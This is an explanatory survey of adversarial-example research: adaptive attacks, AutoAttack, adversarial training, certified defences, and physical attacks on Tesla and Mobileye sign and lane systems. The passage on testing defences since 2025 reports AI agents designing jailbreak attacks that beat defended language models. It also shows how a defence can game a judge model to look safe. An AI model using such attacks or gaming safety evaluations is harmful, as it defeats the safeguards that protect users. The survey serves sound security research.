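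"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes attacks on thirteen published defences. For each defence, the team read the paper and code for a reason it might fail, wrote a loss to exploit that weakness, ran the attack, and revised the loss when progress stalled. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack built to break an earlier defence. Others had maximised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would not have made the model give a wrong answer. Many of the defences that included adversarial training turned out less robust than adversarial training alone.

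One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the outputs jump abruptly, which leaves no useful gradient. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, but the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduces this to 20.44%.

That last figure comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The paper introduced AutoAttack, an automatic test that finds many of the same failures as adaptive attacks. It came out a month after Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

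Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best image so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that rescaled scores cannot distort:

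DLR = − ( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 8 and the other two score 5 and 2, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. It stays at −0.5 if every score becomes 100 times larger, and it rises above zero when a wrong class has the highest score. The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the Square Attack.

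Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For the 49 networks without a random component, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. A single attack is not enough to test a defence. On one network with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, PGD with the ordinary loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while PGD with the rescaled loss left none.

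AutoAttack cannot replace a tailored attack, because its settings are public and someone could build a defence that happens to defeat all four of its methods. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. It was useful because it let any reader check a claim of robustness without first working out how the defence might fail. Nearly all the networks that did best in their study were trained with variants of adversarial training.

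### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

min_θ E[ J(θ, x, y) ]

After deployment, an attacker who knows θ can replace each image x with x + δ, choosing δ within the budget to make the loss as large as possible. A developer who expects this should minimise whatever loss remains after the attacker's choice:

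min_θ E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker picks a new δ for every image, and inside the minimum because the attacker acts after the developer has fixed the parameters.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which came to 0.2 in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs. Minimising the worst-case loss therefore keeps that sum small, which favours a few informative inputs over many weak ones.

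Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with PGD. They also needed to know how the maximum varies with the parameters. By Danskin's theorem, if δ* is the worst change, the slope of the maximum equals the slope of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. PGD finds only an approximate δ*, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the group's repeated PGD runs suggest that the approximation is still good.

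On CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the parameters fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, using the original, correct labels.
5. Move every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the altered photographs.

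For the next batch, the training procedure generates new attacks against the updated network, because a network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples would learn to resist only attacks on its earlier version.

Croce and Hein tested the networks that Mądry's group had released. The MNIST network classified 98.53% of clean digits correctly, and 88.50% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.14% on clean photographs and 44.04% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The accuracies under attack were only 1.1 and 3 points lower than previously reported, while many newer defences had fallen 20 points or more below their reported accuracies. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% on clean photographs and 0% under attack.

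TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates two aims that Mądry's method combines. One part of its loss rewards correct answers on clean images. The other penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image:

J(θ, x, y) + β · max D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

D measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are, and the developer chooses β. A larger β makes the answers more stable but somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy. TRADES scored 84.92% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 53.08% under AutoAttack. This was 2.2 points lower on clean images and 9 points higher under attack than Mądry's network of the same design, at a negligibly smaller budget. On MNIST, TRADES reached about 92.8% under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that TRADES can still mask its gradients under some settings.

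### What adversarial training costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the computing time. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven of them plus the update make training take roughly eight times as long. Using a single attack step from a random starting point avoids most of this extra time. In Croce and Hein's tests, a small network that Wong and colleagues trained this way in 2020 kept 43.21% accuracy under attack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry's much larger network.

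One-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but its accuracy against longer attacks falls to almost nothing. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a case on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. At the smallest of four perturbation budgets, accuracy under attack was 22.68% with a one-step method and 23.78% with a ten-step method. At the largest, it was 0% with the one-step method and 4.13% with the ten-step method.

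Training with many attack steps also overfits, but more gradually. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while on training images it keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 and stopped training near the peak. Their network has 53.42% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, slightly more than the TRADES network, but it is twice as wide. Some of TRADES's apparent advantage over the original method may therefore come from when each group stopped training.

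Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and more data reduces overfitting. The late-2020 leaderboard lists two networks of the same design from the same paper. The one trained with additional images correctly classified 65.87% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, compared with 57.14% for the one trained on the standard 50,000 images.

Lower accuracy on clean images matters most to a company whose product is rarely attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a related design in about half of the cases. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Every ImageNet comparison used the exact design. The gap to the best ordinary networks is larger, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet.

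Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that part of this loss is unavoidable. In a simplified version of their example, one strong input, always +1 or −1, matches the correct label 90% of the time. Another 10,000 weak inputs each lean towards the label by 0.02, with random noise fifty times as large. Averaging the weak inputs cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every input by 0.04 can make the weak inputs lean towards the wrong label, which cuts accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes towards this classifier, which is 7.7 points less accurate on clean inputs because it ignores the weak inputs, even though they help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled photographs suggest that image networks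 rely on similar evidence.

Real datasets may allow a better compromise between accuracy and robustness than this example does. People easily recognise the attacked photographs, so the photographs must contain evidence that is both strong and accurate. The example also doesn't show how large the loss is for any particular dataset. In Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, the average accuracy gap between robust networks and the best ordinary ones fell from about 12 points for robust networks published in 2019 to 8 for those published in 2024, so the loss cannot all be inherent.

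Training against L-infinity changes also gives only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways, as the L2 attacks on Mądry's MNIST network showed. It can even make a network more sensitive to natural conditions such as fog. In a test from RobustBench's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, but a carmaker would have to test for fog separately.

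Robust networks also still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, which is to be expected because one of the two networks had to be wrong on every picture. Seventeen other robust networks, which provide a fairer comparison, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

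### The leaderboard from 2020 to 2026

RobustBench made it possible to track progress at a fixed perturbation budget. It accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop on each image. These rules exclude the three ways of hiding a gradient that Athalye and colleagues identified. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks on the listed networks and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each.

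| Benchmark and budget | Best network from 2020: under attack (clean) | Leader in July 2026: under attack (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.87% (91.10%) | 75.28% (93.6%) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | about 38% (about 68%) | 62.12% (78.80%) |

The July 2026 figures come from Bunzel. RobustBench had no ImageNet ranking in 2020, so the older ImageNet figure is for Salman and colleagues' network, the best from that year among those RobustBench ranked later. Croce and Hein's study, a few months earlier, included one ImageNet network at this budget, which scored 27.6%.

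Robust and ordinary accuracy both improved, so neither improved by reducing the other. Still, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 makes the best CIFAR-10 network fail on a quarter of the test photographs. Ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on the same task when they are not attacked. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so progress there has stopped, at least for now.

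Synthetic data accounts for much of the CIFAR-10 gain. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained an image generator using only the standard CIFAR-10 photographs, then used it to make 100 million more images. A network trained with these images reached 66.10% accuracy under attack, compared with 57.14% for the same design in 2020 without additional data. Even a small network reached 58.50% with the generated images, more than the best large network had reached without them. Since the generator added no outside photographs, the benefit presumably comes from the much larger number of training images, which limits overfitting.

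Later groups used better generators and larger networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a 94-layer network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with roughly 74%. The leader in 2020 had 70 layers. Bunzel instead ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28%. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the internal values of a trained network. Its lead is under two points, and flattening can itself weaken gradients, so the score of Bartoldson's network is a safer measure of progress.

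More scale may not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets became. Human accuracy on the attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because the images are so small that some permitted changes make the object unrecognisable.

On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 ranked networks used no additional training data, so the gain came mainly from newer designs, larger networks and longer training. Reznik and colleagues list four networks at the same budget. The smallest, with 44.5 million parameters, had 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, one with 86.6 million had 49.7%, and two with nearly 200 million had 60.1% and 62.3%. Size alone does not explain the trend, because the four differ in design and the smallest had a shorter training schedule.

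### Testing defences since 2025

Testing has become easier for image classifiers with a fixed limit on perturbation size. AutoAttack still gives a usable first estimate of robustness, and AI agents have started to tailor attacks to individual defences, which Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for 51 implementations of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent succeeded on 21%. Another agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises but on only 13% of the originals, so messy research code was a large part of the difficulty.

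Those agents are now well out of date. *Claudini*, published in March 2026, describes newer agents that designed attack algorithms stronger than any of the more than 30 existing methods they were given. One of these algorithms succeeded every time against a language model trained to resist malicious instructions.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why defences for language models have become harder to evaluate. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the answer is wrong and the change to the input stays within the budget, and a program can check both conditions. An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the reply is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may write anything. Gradients are less useful for finding attacks in text, and people working by hand still found stronger attacks than the automated methods of the time did. Companies also change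 their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test.

Researchers have also repeated the old mistake of testing defences against weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Scores can also be misleading when a second language model judges whether replies are harmful, as is common. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence can get a nearly perfect score by filtering replies with a model similar to the judge. The filter blocks the replies that the judge would have marked as harmful, and harmful replies that both models miss are not counted as harmful.

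## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the model's output. Testing cannot establish this, because an attack that finds nothing may have missed a change that works. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts and a budget of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same budget that the network classified as a two.

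The proof, or certificate, covers only changes up to the stated size. It shows that the output stays the same under those changes, but not that the output is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives the same answer to everything and therefore receives a certificate for every input.

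Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

### Carrying bounds through a network

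Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker who can change each by up to 0.1. The first input can then lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. The network has two units, which replace negative totals with zero (a rule called ReLU, common in image networks) instead of applying an S-shaped curve:

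a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

score = a₁ − a₂ − 0.67

A score above zero means "stop sign", and the unaltered input scores 0.23. The bounds go through the network one line at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| a₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
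| Score | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.67 = −0.17 | 1.2 − 0 − 0.67 = 0.53 |

The lower bound on the score is negative, so the method cannot certify this input, even though no permitted change brings the score below 0.03. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest a₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest a₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7.

For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, intervals with midpoints m and half-widths r become intervals with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Doing this for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical at every training step.

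On an ordinary network, the bounds get looser with each layer until they are often useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight bounds. They computed a second loss in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, and combined it with the ordinary loss. They also raised the allowed perturbation slowly from zero, because training was unstable otherwise.

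The resulting MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 91.95% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, higher than the 88.50% that Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy was much lower on photographs. It was 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 6.13% at 1/255 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, where guessing would score 0.1%.

### Tighter bounds and complete verifiers

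A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, the total inside a₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and a₂ is flat below zero and rises above it. A straight line joining the two ends lies on or above this bent curve, which gives a₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂). Substituting this into the score gives

score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.67

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.02. That is far closer to the true minimum than −0.17, but still too low for a certificate.

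The remaining error comes from the bend in a₂, and a verifier can remove it by treating the two sides separately. If a₂ is above zero, the score is 2x₂ − 0.57, which is at least 0.03. If a₂ is zero, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.67, which is at least 0.13. The score is positive in both cases, so the input is safe. This method is called branch and bound. For larger networks, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), verifiers split the problem, bound each part, and stop when they have proved every part or found a counterexample. A verifier is called complete if it can always reach one of these two results, given enough time.

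The time needed can be enormous because each undecided unit may double the number of cases, so 30 units could produce more than a billion. Better relaxations reduce splitting. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents one that outperforms strong branch-and-bound verifiers on the paper's own benchmarks without any splitting.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verifiers on shared problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound and processes many cases at once on a graphics card. Kaulen also ran it on six image networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases, and those alone took about 35 days of machine time.

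A larger network can be harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, a wider version of one network was more accurate on clean images (85.37% against 83.54%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network, so its true robust accuracy is somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Rounding can also make a verifier's answer wrong for the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

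### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all, so their method works on networks of any size. They add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy, and let the answers vote. The certificate applies to the outcome of the vote, not to the original network. Certifying one image takes four steps:

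1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer, say "stop sign", as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it answers "stop sign".
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of "stop sign" under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return "stop sign" with a certified L2 radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

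With two classes, the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. About 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to about 1.16.

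The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, with 90% of the cloud inside the region where the network answers "stop sign". Altering the image moves the whole cloud, and the vote can change only once half of the cloud has left that region. The region's shape is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst case, which Cohen and colleagues show is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves the image by less than this, more than half of the cloud stays on the near side and the vote doesn't change.

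A real network could have such a wall, so p alone cannot justify a larger radius. Earlier proofs for the same noise gave smaller radii than necessary. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces those proofs back to work on data privacy and adapts smoothing to certify models against poisoned training data.

With more than two classes, the runner-up's probability matters as well:

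R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the top class has a probability of at least 0.9, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64 when a single rival is assumed to get all the remaining probability, and 0.83 when no other class is known to exceed 0.02. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses the first assumption, so it gives the smaller radius even when the second bound holds.

The number of samples limits the certified radius even when the classifier gives every noisy copy of an image the same label. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that unanimous answers can certify is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. More noise raises these limits but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier scored 67% on clean images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

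Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about three kilometres. A vote without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. A carmaker could therefore use the vote on the road but would have to measure certified accuracy beforehand on test pictures. An attacker could also make the classifier abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied, even if the change is within the certified radius.

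The network must recognise objects through heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and passes it to an existing classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The certificate then holds only while both the chosen noise level and the answer stay the same. With 10,000 samples, certifying an image took 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing.

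### Networks with limited slopes

A designer can avoid sampling by building a network whose output changes only slowly as the input changes. If moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than K × d, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the network. With two classes, an input that scores s has a certified radius of |s|/K. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee doesn't have the 0.1% chance of error that comes with sampling.

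A small K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, and a score of 0.5 then certifies a radius of only 0.0005. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. If every layer has a constant of 1, the same score certifies a radius of 0.5.

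*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled up networks with orthogonal weight matrices to as many as 2 billion parameters, using a method that needs less computation to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The largest network classified only 41.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design.

### Certified accuracy from 2020 to 2026

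| Dataset | Norm and radius | Around 2020 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 32.0% (interval bounds) | 35.5% (α,β-CROWN) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 62.6% (orthogonal layers) | 81.7% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 49% (smoothing) | 64.4% (smoothing with diffusion) |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 37% (smoothing) | 52.4% (smoothing with diffusion) |
| ImageNet | L2, 2.0 | 19% (smoothing) | 25.2% (smoothing with several noise levels) |

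The older figures date from 2018 to 2021. LipNeXt was also trained on generated images, unlike the 2021 network. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with diffusion certifies 57.0% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 28.6% at 1.0.

The ImageNet figures for smoothing with diffusion come from Sun and colleagues' tests of the 2022 method. The 2022 method still beats Sun and colleagues' own method at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 if the user picks one noise level to suit those radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) also ranks diffusion methods first on ImageNet, although the method it proposes is 9 to 12 times faster.

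The least progress has been on L-infinity changes of 8/255. The 35.5% in the table may not be the record, because *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that networks with limited slopes get the best results for changes of this size. Still, the best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under attacks of the same size. Much of the difference comes from training for provability, since the network with 35.5% certified accuracy gets only 57.19% of clean images right. Developers who want a proof for changes of this size currently have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

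### Do small norm balls describe real attackers?

Each radius above is that of a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing real situation where those rules apply. Small norm balls don't easily meet that standard, because an attacker putting a sticker on a road sign, for example, has no reason to keep the L2 distance below 0.5.

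A sticker that covers 1% of a 224-by-224 picture and darkens every colour value there by half the range changes the picture by an L2 distance of about 19, far outside an L2 radius of 1. A radius of 1 allows a drastic change to a single pixel, but if every colour value in the picture changes equally, each can move by less than one step out of 255. A certificate in one norm can therefore give very little protection against an attacker who works in another.

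Cullen and colleagues think certificates may even harm security. A deployed system doesn't know the correct label, so it may certify an image that an attacker has already altered. Attackers who can see the certified radii also learn where not to search. Buyers who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, so Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater". They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit.

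The main argument for certified defences, and one that Cohen and colleagues gave for working on them, is that proofs end the cycle of broken defences, at least for the changes they cover. No future attack can lower the 49% accuracy they certified on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, unless their proof or code contains a mistake. This seems a real advantage. Certificates can create false confidence, but stating the radius and norm plainly seems a better response to that danger than giving up on proofs.

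Certificates can also cover perturbations other than those in L2 or L-infinity balls. *CertMask* (2025) certifies image classifiers against any square patch covering up to 3% of an ImageNet picture, which is much closer to what a person with a sticker can do. *FocusBranch* (2026) handles attackers who change only a few pixels, though the largest networks it was tested on have thousands of units. Physical movement is harder to certify against. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, and its example is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

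Proofs are easiest to apply to networks with few inputs, each with a physical meaning. Another benchmark in the competition uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify a range of flight situations and the advice that would be wrong in them, then use a verifier to check the whole range. Nobody can describe every picture that contains a stop sign in this way, so certificates for camera networks still apply to one picture at a time.

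## Attacks on cameras, cars and malware filters in use

The attacks described so far mostly alter the numbers in a stored image, and they often fail once someone prints the result and puts it in front of a camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, explain why. The distance, angle and lighting change as the car moves. Digital attacks also usually alter the background, which an attacker cannot control on a real road. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. The change may also be too faint for the camera to detect. Steps of about 1 in 255 were enough to fool Inception v3, but changes that small can easily disappear in camera noise.

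Distance alone can erase an adversarial pattern. A sign that is 80 pixels wide at 10 metres is only 20 pixels wide at 40 metres, so each pixel averages what was a four-by-four block. If the attack lightened half of that block and darkened the other half by the same amount, the changes cancel out.

### Changes that survive the camera

The usual remedy is to look for a single change that works on average over many views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Anish Athalye and colleagues, introduced this method under the name "expectation over transformation":

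min_δ E[ J(θ, t(x + δ), y*) ], with t drawn at random from T

Here δ is the change, y* is the class the attacker wants, and T is a collection of transformations such as rotating, shrinking, dimming and blurring. At each step the attacker applies several random transformations from T, computes the gradient for each resulting view, and adjusts δ in the direction that helps most on average. Details that help from one angle but hurt from others cancel out, so the remaining pattern tends to be coarse and easy to see. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used the same averaging against defences that relied on randomness.

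For a solid object, t can include drawing a three-dimensional shape from a random viewpoint. Athalye's group used this method to compute a surface pattern for a model turtle, which they then printed in 3D. An image classifier took it for a rifle in most cases, even from different angles, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Also in 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues designed an "adversarial patch", a printed picture that an attacker can place beside an object without altering the object. They optimised it over random positions, sizes and backgrounds, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. The patch is conspicuous, and it works because a classifier must give one answer for the whole picture.

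Eykholt and colleagues wanted to attack a real, full-sized stop sign. They confined the change to the sign, shaped it to look like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. They also optimised over real photographs of signs, because simulated views might miss physical effects. They then photographed the altered signs from set distances and angles, and filmed them from a car driving towards them. They tested two classifiers, each named after the collection of sign pictures it had learned from:

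| Attack | Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Success when stationary | Success in video from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates come from classifiers that the team had built and could inspect fully. Each classifier also received a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene, using a network called a detector. Another group soon tested the stickers on detectors and gave the result in the title of its paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector. They had never claimed to have beaten a product,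 and in their own FAQ, quoted in Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Show Simple Stickers Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017), they warned that the attack would "most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars."

### Tests on products in 2019 and 2020

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes an attack on the automatic wipers of a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The car controlled its wipers by passing images from a wide-angle camera to a neural network, which returned a rain score between 0 and 1. The team had already broken into the car's computer, so they could feed in images and read the score. Each attempt took at least a second, which made ZOO and substitute models too slow. They instead kept 50 candidate patterns and moved each towards the best ones found so far. This raised the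 score of one image from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with a change that people could hardly see.

That pattern could not be used outside the computer because nobody can alter every pixel the camera records. The team put a television in front of the car and used the car's camera to search for a pattern that would work. Fine specks had little effect, probably because the camera could not resolve them, but a blotchier texture turned on the wipers when the windscreen was dry.

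The lane tests were more serious. The team first tried to make the car miss a lane line, but this worked only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which might also lead it to detect a line where there was none. They therefore stuck a few small markers on the road at a junction. With automatic steering on, the car followed the markers into the oncoming lane. Breaking into the car had helped the team study its software, but the markers would work on a car that nobody had broken into.

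In replies included in Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement, Tesla said that drivers would never encounter a television in front of the windscreen and could always control the wipers by hand. It called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. The reply about the wipers is reasonable, but the one about steering assumes that the driver has enough time to take over. In *New Directions?*, Anderson writes that even an airline crew needs about eight seconds to regain control properly after an autopilot fails. Later work by Sato and colleagues, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), used patches on the road surface to make lane-centring systems steer cars out of their lane within a driver's reaction time.

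In February 2020 the security company McAfee published a test of altered speed-limit signs. Its researchers designed stickers using their own classifier and a webcam, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with cameras made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. When the researchers tried using fewer stickers, they found that a single two-inch strip of black tape on the "3" was enough. One car could set its cruising speed from the signs it read, and began to accelerate towards 85 before the tester braked. This seemed to work only with an early version of the cruise-control feature, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way.

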